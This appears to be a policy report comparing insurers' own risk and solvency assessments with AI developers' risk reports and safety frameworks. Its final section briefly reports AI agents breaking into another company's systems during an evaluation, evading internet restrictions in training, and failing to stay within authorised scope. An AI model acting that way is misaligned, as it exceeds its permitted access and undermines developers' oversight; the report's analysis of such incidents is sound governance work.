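*Risk Management, Product Offerings, and Consumer Surplus* (Ellis, Ellul and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of changes to products. It uses the mandate's staggered rollout to study annuities, which now bring in nearly 70% of US life insurers' premium revenue.

A variable annuity puts the customer's money into investment funds, and the insurer often guarantees a minimum payout even if the funds fall. This guarantee can be very expensive for the insurer because a market crash affects every customer at once. The return on an index-linked annuity depends, within limits, on a share index, and the customer typically bears part of any fall.

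Variable annuity guarantees and index-linked annuities can partly offset each other. When share prices fall, the insurer expects to pay more on the guarantees but owes less on the index-linked annuities. A department that manages only one of the products can easily miss this, whereas enterprise risk management (ERM) is supposed to identify such connections.

After the mandate, insurers offered fewer risky guarantees, raised fees on their riskiest products and moved from traditional variable annuities towards index-linked ones. Ellis and colleagues attribute these changes partly to the cost of complying. They also think the mandate corrected insurers' mistakes about how risky the guarantees were and how the products interacted.

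EIOPA wants ORSAs to influence decisions like these. The changes went further than the Swiss insurers' survey answers would suggest, since few of those firms said the ORSA had changed their pricing. They also fit the prediction that firms will act on an assessment when they learn from it that they are charging too little. Low interest rates were making guarantees more expensive throughout the 2010s, so a simple comparison of annuities before and after the mandate would be weak evidence of its effect. The mandate's staggered dates across states help because insurers in every state faced the same interest rates.

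Ellis and colleagues also built a model of supply and demand to estimate how the changes affected customers. They found substantial losses in consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay. As an invented example, suppose one customer would pay up to $1,500 a year for a guarantee and another up to $1,100. At a fee of $1,000, their surpluses are $500 and $100. If the fee rises to $1,200, the first customer's surplus falls to $300 and the second stops buying, so their combined surplus falls by half.

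Whether this loss is a bad result depends on why the fee rose. If providing the guarantee costs the insurer $1,150 a year, the old fee was too low, and shareholders were paying the difference. If the insurer had sold enough of these guarantees and then failed, its other customers might have paid as well. The second customer valued the guarantee at less than it cost to provide, so losing that sale does not make society poorer. But if the guarantee costs only $1,020 and most of the increase pays for compliance, customers lose more than they need to.

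The model includes both causes, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that the mandate improved financial stability but left consumers worse off. Their evidence that insurers changed their products is more direct than their estimate of consumers' loss, which depends on assumptions about which products customers would have chosen at other prices.

### What investors expected

Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies*, studied share prices as the ORSA Model Act moved through the NAIC. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around a news event with the return expected from the market's movement. If an insurer's shares normally rise and fall with the market but gain 3% on a day when the market gains 1%, the abnormal return is 2%.

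The NAIC debated the act for more than a year and a half. In the earlier draft of their study, Eastman and Xu reported that insurers with and without ERM both had negative abnormal returns on some important dates before November 2011, when an NAIC group first adopted the ORSA Guidance Manual. They attributed these returns to uncertainty about what the act would require. On important dates after the adoption, insurers that already had ERM generally gained, and those without it generally lost.

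Investors therefore expected the law to matter to insurers, but this doesn't show whether they expected better risk management. An insurer without ERM would have to spend money on it, and its shares could fall even if investors thought the new committees would be useless. An insurer that already had ERM could gain just because its competitors would face new costs. If investors had expected the requirement to benefit unprepared insurers more than it cost them, those insurers' shares should have risen.

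Share prices also reflect only what investors expect shareholders to gain or lose. An event study would therefore show a negative result for a rule that cost shareholders a little and protected customers a great deal.

### Four studies of one policy

The studies of violations, taxes and annuities all depend on the same sequence of state laws, so they do not independently confirm one another. Hills and colleagues took the adoption dates, and most of their method for assigning each insurer to a lead state, from Krupa's study, so any mistakes in these would affect both studies. Researchers who keep testing new outcomes against the same dates will also find some changes by chance. On average, one in 20 outcomes that the mandate did not affect would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody knows how many outcomes researchers have tested without publishing the results.

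Two of the studies had also not been published in a journal as of the latest versions found. Krupa (2025) listed the violations study as a working paper in a CV updated that summer, and Ellis and colleagues issued theirs as a discussion paper in December 2025.

The states adopted the duty over only a few years, which limits how much the staggered dates can help isolate its effect. In the violations study, about 84% of the firm-years belong to insurers whose lead states adopted it between 2013 and 2015, and all 33 lead states in the sample had adopted it by 2017. After that, the only insurers without the duty were the small ones below the threshold, which already had hardly any violations. The finding that violations stayed high for five years therefore depends heavily on the comparison with these small insurers, which was the least convincing one from the start.

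States were also adopting other NAIC model laws on group supervision and corporate governance in these years. If a legislature passed some of these along with its ORSA law, the researchers might attribute the combined effect to the ORSA alone.

Some errors probably make the estimates too small. Hills and colleagues counted an insurer as covered from the year its lead state adopted the duty, but no insurer filed a report before 2015. By then, insurers in states that adopted the duty later knew it was coming and could prepare early. The researchers also tested a group's total revenue against the $500 million threshold, but a group can collect up to $1 billion and still be exempt, so they probably counted some exempt groups as covered.

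The average effect also doesn't show how many insurers used their ORSAs. Insurers with careful assessments and insurers with copied ones are recorded as covered from the same date. The average would be 6.4 points whether the duty made every insurer 6.4 points more likely to commit a violation, or made one insurer in four 25.6 points more likely and left the rest unchanged. The studies are therefore evidence against the claim that the ORSA is paperwork at every insurer, but they are compatible with its being paperwork at most.

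A stronger test would compare insurers that already had ERM before the mandate with those that had to create it. If managers learned something new from complying, the insurers that had to create ERM should have changed more. Hills and colleagues instead split their sample by the complexity of annual reports, which is a less direct measure of how much managers had to learn.

The study covers only listed insurers, partly because customers own mutual insurers and managers there have different incentives. This leaves out a large part of the industry, but mutuals could be used to test the explanation, since their managers have less reason to raise profits by paying claims slowly. The increase in violations should be smaller at mutuals if learning about costs caused it, but similar if regulators had become better at finding violations.

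None of the four studies observed a board. The closest evidence is on chief executives' pay, which boards set. According to Hills and colleagues, Krupa found no sign that, after the mandate, insurers changed how strongly this pay rewarded risk-taking. A board could have used its ORSA well without changing pay, but managers could also have made the changes in tax, claims and products without the board.

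### Whose benefit counts

Despite these doubts, the mandate more likely than not changed some insurers' decisions, because researchers found changes in several parts of the business. The changes make most sense as decisions that benefited the insurers, and their effects on other people were mixed.

| Decision | Change after the mandate | Likely benefit to the insurer | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
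| Claims and premiums | More recorded violations | Lower payouts or higher premiums, with mostly small fines | Customers lose if the conduct really worsened |
| Tax | Less aggressive positions | Less risk to cash flow | Governments probably collect more |
| Annuities | Fewer risky guarantees and higher fees | Prices closer to the true cost | Buyers pay more or go without, but insurers are more stable |
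| Overall risk | Less volatile share prices | Fewer large losses | Customers may be safer from a failure |

Coglianese and Lazer's model can describe this with one addition. In the model, a firm carries out a plan if its own gain, $M$, is positive. Let $E$ be the plan's effect on everyone else. The plan makes society better off only if

$$M + E > 0.$$

The violations study raises the possibility that required analysis reveals plans that would make money for an insurer but harm others by a larger amount. The slow-paying insurer, for instance, expected to gain $185,000 a year. If its customers suffered $400,000 worth of hardship, society would be $215,000 worse off, not counting any money others received from the fine or lawsuit.

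US regulators introduced the ORSA mainly to keep insurers solvent, and the steadier share prices and safer annuities are consistent with that aim. They rely on other rules to protect customers from unfair treatment. If managers now calculate the cost of breaking those rules more accurately, the size of the penalties matters more. With a fine above $200,000, paying claims on time would again be cheaper for the hypothetical insurer. A higher fine for late payment also wouldn't discourage candor in the ORSA as a capital demand might, because the fine would depend on how the insurer treated its customers rather than on what it wrote in its assessment.

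A supervisor who checks only whether the ORSA changed a decision could approve of the slow-paying insurer. That insurer could produce an earlier plan to pay promptly, a calculation from its ORSA and a new claims policy, which is better evidence of use than most insurers could offer. The supervisor would have to ask about the customers to see the problem.

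## Failures and shocks under the ORSA duty

A working ORSA should reveal serious trouble before the insurer fails. A supervisor could check this by rereading a failed insurer's last few assessments for the problem that caused the failure. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders have to rely on EIOPA's collection of past cases, the notices that supervisors issue when an insurer collapses, and what supervisors published about the 2020 pandemic, which put healthy insurers under strain too.

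### EIOPA's database of failures and near misses

EIOPA has collected cases of insurer failures and near misses from national supervisors since 2014. It counts an insurer as failed once it is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. It also counts a case as a failure if policyholders lost something, or if taxpayers or a guarantee scheme (a fund that protects a failed insurer's customers) had to pay. A near miss is an insurer that recovered in its original form but would not have survived without its supervisor's intervention. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) analysed the causes of the first 180 cases: 87 failures, 73 near misses and 20 still unresolved.

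Supervisors could name up to five causes for each case. They most often named a lack of necessary skills among managers or staff, and inadequate governance and control. They also marked the key problem in each case, and ranking the causes by how often they were the key problem gives a slightly different order.

| Rank | Key problem in failures | Key problem in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managers or staff without the necessary skills | Badly estimated technical provisions |
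| 2 | Badly estimated technical provisions | Weak governance and control |
| 3 | Weak governance and control | Market losses |
| 4 | Poor investments, or assets that did not match liabilities | Managers or staff without the necessary skills |
| 5 | Fraud | Poor investments, or assets that did not match liabilities |

An ORSA could easily miss two of these problems. Every ORSA starts from the insurer's balance sheet, so it inherits any mistake in the technical provisions. If the invented flood insurer had underestimated its future claims by €20 million, its true own funds would be €130 million, less than the €140 million it calculates it needs. Its ORSA would still show a €10 million surplus. Fraud is even harder for an ORSA to catch, because a manager who is stealing from the insurer won't list the theft among the insurer's risks. EIOPA found no near miss in which fraud was the key problem.

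EIOPA noted that the leading causes had changed little since the Sharma Report. This may be partly because EIOPA gave supervisors a list of causes taken largely from that report. Like the Sharma group, the supervisors also judged the managers already knowing which insurers had got into trouble.

EIOPA's second report titled *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) looked at how insurers and supervisors responded to failures and near misses. Stronger governance and risk management was the third most common measure in near misses and the fifth most common in failures. EIOPA warned that supervisors may use some measures mainly in the easier cases, so this difference may not mean that better governance saves insurers.

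This is weak evidence about the ORSA, because most of these insurers got into trouble before Solvency II required one. EIOPA's percentages imply that only about 15 of the 180 cases began in 2016, the first year of the new regime, and many of those insurers had probably made their mistakes earlier. EIOPA's 2021 report extended the database to 219 cases and to 2020, but it examined rescues, liquidations and cross-border problems and did not repeat the analysis of causes.

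Comparing the number of cases before and after 2016 would also be misleading, because EIOPA first asked each supervisor for its five most economically significant cases since 2000, and later for up to five more in each update. Suppose one insurer in a country gets into serious trouble every year. The country's supervisor would report five of the 15 cases from 2000 to 2014, but could report all five from 2016 to 2020. Trouble would appear three times as frequent in the database, even though the actual rate had not changed.

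EIOPA also asked which signals had helped supervisors to spot trouble early, or could have done so. Falling capital was by far the most common, in 35 of the 51 life cases and 74 of the 95 non-life cases. This is to be expected, since a breach of the capital rules is one of the things that makes a case a near miss. The ORSA was not on EIOPA's list of possible signals. The closest entry was a gap between the risk an insurer wanted to take and the risk it could bear, which supervisors reported in nine of the life cases. Stress-test results were not in the top 20. However, many insurers would have had no ORSA for supervisors to use before 2016.

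### The collapse of FWU Life

FWU Life Insurance Lux, a Luxembourg life insurer, had been under the ORSA duty for more than eight years when it failed. Its customers lived in several countries, and its only shareholder was a German holding company, FWU AG. According to *Insolvency of FWU Life Insurance Lux S.A* (2024), a notice from the Luxembourg insurance supervisor, the Commissariat aux Assurances (CAA), the insurer reported on 19 July 2024 that it no longer met its SCR or its Minimum Capital Requirement. At the same time, its parent filed for insolvency in Munich because it had too much debt. Four days later the CAA froze the assets that backed the insurer's policies, which stopped the insurer from paying customers.

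The insurer had three months to meet the minimum requirement again and six months to meet the SCR. On 22 October it told the CAA that it had met the minimum requirement again. In *Implementation of the short-term finance scheme* (2024), the CAA accepted that the insurer had corrected the shortfall but doubted the exact figure. It was unsure about tax debts in several countries, reinsurers' right to cancel their contracts, and the cost of compensating customers who had been mis-sold the insurer's policies. The insurer still lacked enough eligible assets to cover its liabilities to policyholders, partly because it was struggling to recover money owed by its parent and another group company. The CAA had asked the parent for a plan to restore the group's solvency, but the parent did not provide one.

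The six months ran out in January 2025 with the liabilities still not covered. The CAA declared that the recovery plan had failed and asked a court to liquidate the insurer (*Failure of the recovery plan*, 2025). The court did so on 31 January and gave creditors three years to file claims, according to Delano's *FWU Life Insurance Lux liquidation process officially begins* (2025). EIOPA's draft advice on guarantee schemes (2026) cites public claims that the failure affects about 250,000 policyholders with policies worth around €300 million. It adds that they may still recover some of the value, depending on how the liquidation goes.

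FWU Life's ORSA is not public, and these three CAA notices do not mention it, so they do not show whether the insurer had assessed what would happen if its parent collapsed. The question was clearly important. The insurer in the earlier example had own funds of €100 million and an SCR of €60 million. If its parent owed it €70 million and went bankrupt without repaying anything, its own funds would fall to €30 million, half the SCR. A projection in which business goes as planned would not show this risk, but a reverse stress test should find it quickly.

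At least three accounts of what happened fit the public record. FWU Life's staff may never have considered the parent's collapse. They may have considered it but assumed that the insurer would recover most of its money. Or they may have described the danger accurately to directors who could not make their only shareholder repay. The first case calls for better analysis in the ORSA, and the second for directors who challenge assumptions. In the third case, the ORSA would have worked as a warning, and the fault would lie with the owner or with a supervisor who read the report and did too little.

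The CAA had already fined FWU Life €200,000 in August 2022 for shortcomings in its governance and product supervision, according to The Connexion's *'Assurance vie' firm in debt, 30,000 contracts in France at risk*. The supervisor therefore knew of governance problems almost two years before the collapse. It is not known whether the CAA had also criticised the ORSA, and a fine for poor product supervision does not show that the insurer had misjudged its capital. Poor product supervision can still become expensive, as the later uncertainty about compensation for mis-selling suggests.

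Under Solvency II, an insurer must warn its supervisor as soon as it sees a risk of missing its SCR within the next three months, and the ORSA's check on continuous compliance should help it see this coming. The CAA's notices mention only the report of 19 July, when the insurer had already breached both requirements. However, these are short public notices, and supervisors do not usually publish earlier private warnings.

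### Rescued insurers

An insurer's survival is no better evidence of the quality of its ORSA than its failure would be. EIOPA calls Eurovita, an Italian life insurer, a near miss because national measures prevented its failure and policyholders lost nothing. With less help, Eurovita could have failed with the same ORSA, so the label does not show whether that assessment was good or bad.

EIOPA also chose its recent examples for a different purpose. It wants every EU country to have a guarantee scheme that meets common standards, so it studied failures such as FWU Life and Gefion, in which customers' protection depended on where they lived. It left out Elements, another failed insurer, because other measures had prevented significant losses to policyholders. This is reasonable in a paper about compensation, but a study of warnings would need to include both Elements and FWU Life. Insurance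 Europe, the insurers' trade body, objected that EIOPA's draft gave no quantitative assessment of the need for common schemes, and said an overview of failures and near-failures was key. It has an interest in avoiding the cost of new schemes, but the same overview would help anyone trying to judge the ORSA.

### The pandemic as a test of healthy insurers

The 2020 pandemic avoids part of this problem because it reached well-run and badly run insurers at about the same time. A supervisor could ask whether an insurer had modelled a pandemic beforehand and whether, as Article 45 requires, it redid its ORSA without delay once its risks had changed.

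The flood insurer shows why the delay matters. Suppose it completed its ORSA in December 2019 and reported own funds €10 million above its own estimate of what it needed. In spring 2020 its commercial buildings lose tenants and fall in value by €20 million. The pandemic has not damaged any insured houses, but own funds have fallen to €130 million, €10 million less than the insurer needs by that estimate. If it waits for its next yearly assessment, its board could approve a dividend in June based on a surplus that no longer exists.

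EIOPA adopted its *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) in June 2021, more than a year after the first European lockdowns. The statement focused on how national supervisors, to whom it was addressed, should supervise the internal processes that a good ORSA needs. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2021), EIOPA described the ORSA as an important and effective tool for managing risk, and an assessment made in those circumstances was meant to give insight into the pandemic's potential impact. EIOPA published the statement in July with an announcement, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), which said it expected that most insurers had by then included a pandemic scenario.

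This was an expectation rather than a finding, and insurers could easily meet it. By July 2021 nearly all of them would have completed at least one regular ORSA since the pandemic began. An insurer that ignored the duty to reassess without delay and only added a pandemic scenario to its next regular report would have satisfied EIOPA just as well as one that redid its ORSA in April 2020.

Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, argued in *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) that existing rules already covered most of what EIOPA proposed, though it agreed that insurers should assess their solvency in light of the pandemic. It also called the pandemic "not a new risk in itself", because it acted through risks that insurers already faced. This second point is partly right. An insurer that had tested a fall in property values together with a rise in claims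 could have been well prepared without a pandemic scenario, while one that had modelled only extra deaths could have missed the effect of closed shops and offices. But the test in Article 45 is whether the insurer's risk profile has changed significantly, and familiar risks can change it as much as new ones.

EIOPA recognised the danger of asking for too much, and its *Consultation on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* sought a balance between explaining what supervisors expected and respecting the ORSA as the insurer's own exercise. If an insurer wrote a pandemic scenario because EIOPA expected one, the scenario would show that the insurer follows guidance but give little evidence of whether it could have recognised the danger of a pandemic in 2019.

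The Irish central bank found that many insurers tested one risk at a time, which gives some reason to doubt that they had looked at such events carefully. Supervisors already hold the reports, so they could be much more precise by counting how many ORSAs from 2018 and 2019 contained a pandemic or a similar combined shock, and how many insurers carried out an extra assessment in the spring of 2020. It would be even more useful to ask which dividends or investment plans changed afterwards, leaving out changes that supervisors had demanded.

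### Failures that never happened

Even complete access to failed insurers' ORSAs would not settle whether the ORSA prevents failure. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 insurers take their ORSAs seriously and 700 only produce a document. Over ten years, 1% of the first group and 2% of the second fail, which makes three failures and 14. An investigator who studied only the 17 failures would find that 82% had poor ORSAs, but would not see that 70% of all the insurers did too. Even if the quality of the ORSA made no difference, 14 or more of the 17 failed insurers would have poor ORSAs by chance about one time in five.

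In this example, serious ORSAs halve the risk of failure and save three insurers, but nobody could identify which three. EIOPA's database would probably miss them too, because it covers only failures and near misses. By definition, it excludes the ORSA's clearest successes, in which the ORSA reveals a problem and the insurer's board fixes it before the supervisor has to intervene.

Recamara reports in *Revealed* that a Canadian compensation fund identified 965 insurer failures in 71 countries between 2000 and 2024. Researchers who also knew how many insurers operated in each country could compare failure rates before and after an ORSA duty began. In the EU, however, the ORSA arrived together with a new capital requirement and new governance rules, so any of the three could explain a fall in failures.

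Supervisors could learn more by adding a few questions to EIOPA's database. For each new case, the national supervisor could record whether the insurer had named the main cause in its last ORSA before the trouble, how large a loss it had estimated and what its board did about it. The supervisor should answer the same questions for a similar insurer that survived, because otherwise EIOPA would still have nothing to compare the failures with. Once a court has ordered an insurer's liquidation, the supervisor could also consider publishing its last ORSA, since the firm has few trade secrets left to protect. However, directors of a struggling insurer might be less frank if they thought the ORSA could be published, at a time when the supervisor most needs them to be open.

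## What this implies for AI developers' self-assessments

Unlike insurers, the leading AI developers publish much of what they write about their own risks. Before they release a new model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might act against their instructions. They then decide what safeguards it needs. Developers began doing this voluntarily, but laws in the EU and California now require it of the largest ones. These laws let developers choose most of the method, as Article 45 does for insurers.

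### What developers assess, and under which rules

The closest equivalent to an ORSA report is the Risk Report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) requires each report to cover the threats the company considers, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and what has changed in its practices since the last report.

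Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally receive the report after this decision. They must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the dangers other developers' models already create.

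OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

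The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

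California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to a state emergency office. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. An office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers, will oversee those duties. Illinois' SB 315 will add audits from 2028.

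A company can keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. According to its policy, Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, California can hold Anthropic to the weaker document, while the stronger one remains voluntary. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state some authority over what a developer writes elsewhere.

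### How they compare with the ORSA

| | ORSA in the EU | Anthropic and OpenAI's own policies | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External minimum standard | SCR | None | Required topics and steps, but no common risk limit | Defines a catastrophe, but sets no acceptable probability |
| Own view beyond the minimum | Overall solvency needs | The whole assessment | The developer's own criteria and analysis | The developer's own framework |
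| Owner on the board | The whole board | Executives decide; the board is informed (Anthropic) or a committee oversees (OpenAI) | A board or similar body oversees; named managers own the risks | The developer describes its own governance |
| Duty to use the result | Take it into account in strategy | The company's own promises | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | Comply with the published framework |
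| Reader with power to act | National supervisor | None outside the company | AI Office | State attorney general |

Anthropic's arrangement for ownership is closer to the American ORSA than to the European one, because executives take responsibility for the assessment and directors normally just get a copy. Requiring board approval for marginal-risk arguments is sensible, because a company with careless competitors could use such an argument to excuse almost anything. But the requirement applies only if the argument played a "major role", and the executives who want to proceed are likely to be the ones who decide whether it did.

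Anthropic has an internal check that ORSA rules lack. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. Many of these employees know whether a safeguard described in the report exists, which an outside reader would struggle to find out.

The EU code has the strongest duty to use the result. An insurer's board may overrule its ORSA, but a developer that signs the code promises to stop if the risk is unacceptable. However, the developer itself defines "unacceptable". The AI Office can challenge that definition, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to change a decision about a model that brings in billions.

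### Is there anything like the SCR?

Anyone who saw the flood insurer's own figure beside its SCR could ask why they differed by €40 million. The comparison worked because regulators had written the SCR formula, every insurer applied it in the same way, and no insurer could change it.

AI developers' closest equivalent is a capability threshold, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research was thoroughly tested in 2026. This threshold is the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. One way to reach it is if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of $9^2 = 81$.

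In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of 2 falls inside that range, so honest analysts could put Anthropic on either side of it.

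METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

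Anthropic changed its position within days. The prospectus for its upcoming public share sale first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an amendment of 10 November, which said that the company had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, which may have encouraged caution, but METR's findings had also just come out.

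A written threshold was useful here because METR could compare it with the evidence and disagree in public. That would have been much harder if Anthropic had only called its risks "low". Most of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does rely on such verbal labels. Its headings call some dangers "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely", so two readers could agree with every heading and still differ tenfold on the probability of a catastrophe.

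But unlike an insurer subject to the SCR, Anthropic wrote the threshold itself. It revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, a month before the Risk Report that applied it. The July version makes clear that a steady overall rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if the rate would fall without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That is a fair reason, but an insurer that found the SCR badly defined would still have to meet it.

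The consequences differ even more. An insurer that falls below its SCR has six months to recover. Under Anthropic's own plan, a developer that crosses the company's threshold has to improve its security, monitor its AI development closely and get an outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, mainly when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched, but it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

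OpenAI's thresholds have a clearer consequence, because development of a Critical model cannot continue without safeguards. But those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

Could a regulator supply the missing number? SB 53 already defines a catastrophe, roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A rule like the SCR would add a maximum probability:

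$$P(\text{catastrophe within a year}) \le p.$$

Suppose the regulator chose $p$ = 1 in 10,000 for each developer. To be 95% confident from experience alone that developers met this standard, it would need $n$ years without a catastrophe, where

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \approx 30{,}000.$$

With ten developers, that takes 3,000 years. The SCR's standard is also hard to verify, but insurers suffer smaller losses all the time, and supervisors can calibrate a formula on those. An AI regulator could collect data on near misses, such as models that escape their test environments, but nobody yet knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe.

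An external minimum for AI would therefore have to apply to something an inspector can check. Security is one candidate. Anthropic's policy already refers to a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation, and recommends roughly the fourth level for the whole industry once AI can automate research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally.

Time is another possible baseline. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An inspector could check the dates without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk. A developer could then apply its own view of risk by waiting longer before using a model it considered more dangerous. This would restore some of what the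 ORSA gets from the SCR, although a fixed wait would be the same for harmless and dangerous models.

### Did the assessments drive decisions in 2026?

The order of events at AI developers is often public, so outsiders can at least ask whether the assessment came before the decision and what else happened at the time.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, which had committed it to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, by pausing if necessary. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays depends largely on those competitors.

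Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped, the careless ones would set the pace, but it said this situation had not yet arisen. So no finding forced the change, and in the insurer's terms the company loosened a limit before it had to breach it. The argument about competitors is serious, and the dates don't prove that the harder assessments caused the rewrite. But a board that relaxes a limit just as compliance becomes difficult to show should expect suspicion. GovAI, a research organisation, thought in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

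On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Reuters reported that it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The assessment appears to have affected what the company did, because its own tests produced an unwelcome result and its own rules imposed restrictions in response.

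However, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. When OpenAI explained its stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both this incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The tests account for the rating, but it is impossible to tell whether they alone would have led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks, as it announced on the same day.

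OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The rating changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

**OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra.** In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved this model's planned October release after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest of the three cases, because OpenAI had set a date, got a bad result and made a costly change of plan. But only days earlier, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI had paused other work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. A company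 that has just had such an incident will take a bad test result more seriously than it otherwise would.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic would wait longer if these improvements were not good enough by then. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. The announcement came less than three weeks after the company said it had met its research threshold, and it addresses the dangers that threshold covers. It also followed a summer of hacking incidents and came amid public pressure. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, places the announcement in the context of the coming change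 of control in Congress, where Democrats had joined calls for an AI law.

These developers seem to change plans more visibly than most European insurers did in the first year of the ORSA. The comparison slightly favors the developers, because the press covers shelved models but usually not ignored warnings. In all three cases where a developer became more cautious, it did so after an incident. Before running its tests, a developer could publish what result would stop the release, which would make its next decision easier to interpret.

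### What carries over from insurance

Some of the evidence from insurance applies almost unchanged to AI developers. Supervisors found that insurers fixed missing policies and outdated scenarios but continued to leave results unused, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to find decisions easier to change than documents. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers procedure, not outcomes. Power's account of auditing suggests that such a review will improve the procedures it checks.

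Staff surveys need the same caution. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR's measure of progress had not quite doubled. The two figures measure different things, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But a company that relied on the survey would think it was moving much faster than METR's measure indicates.

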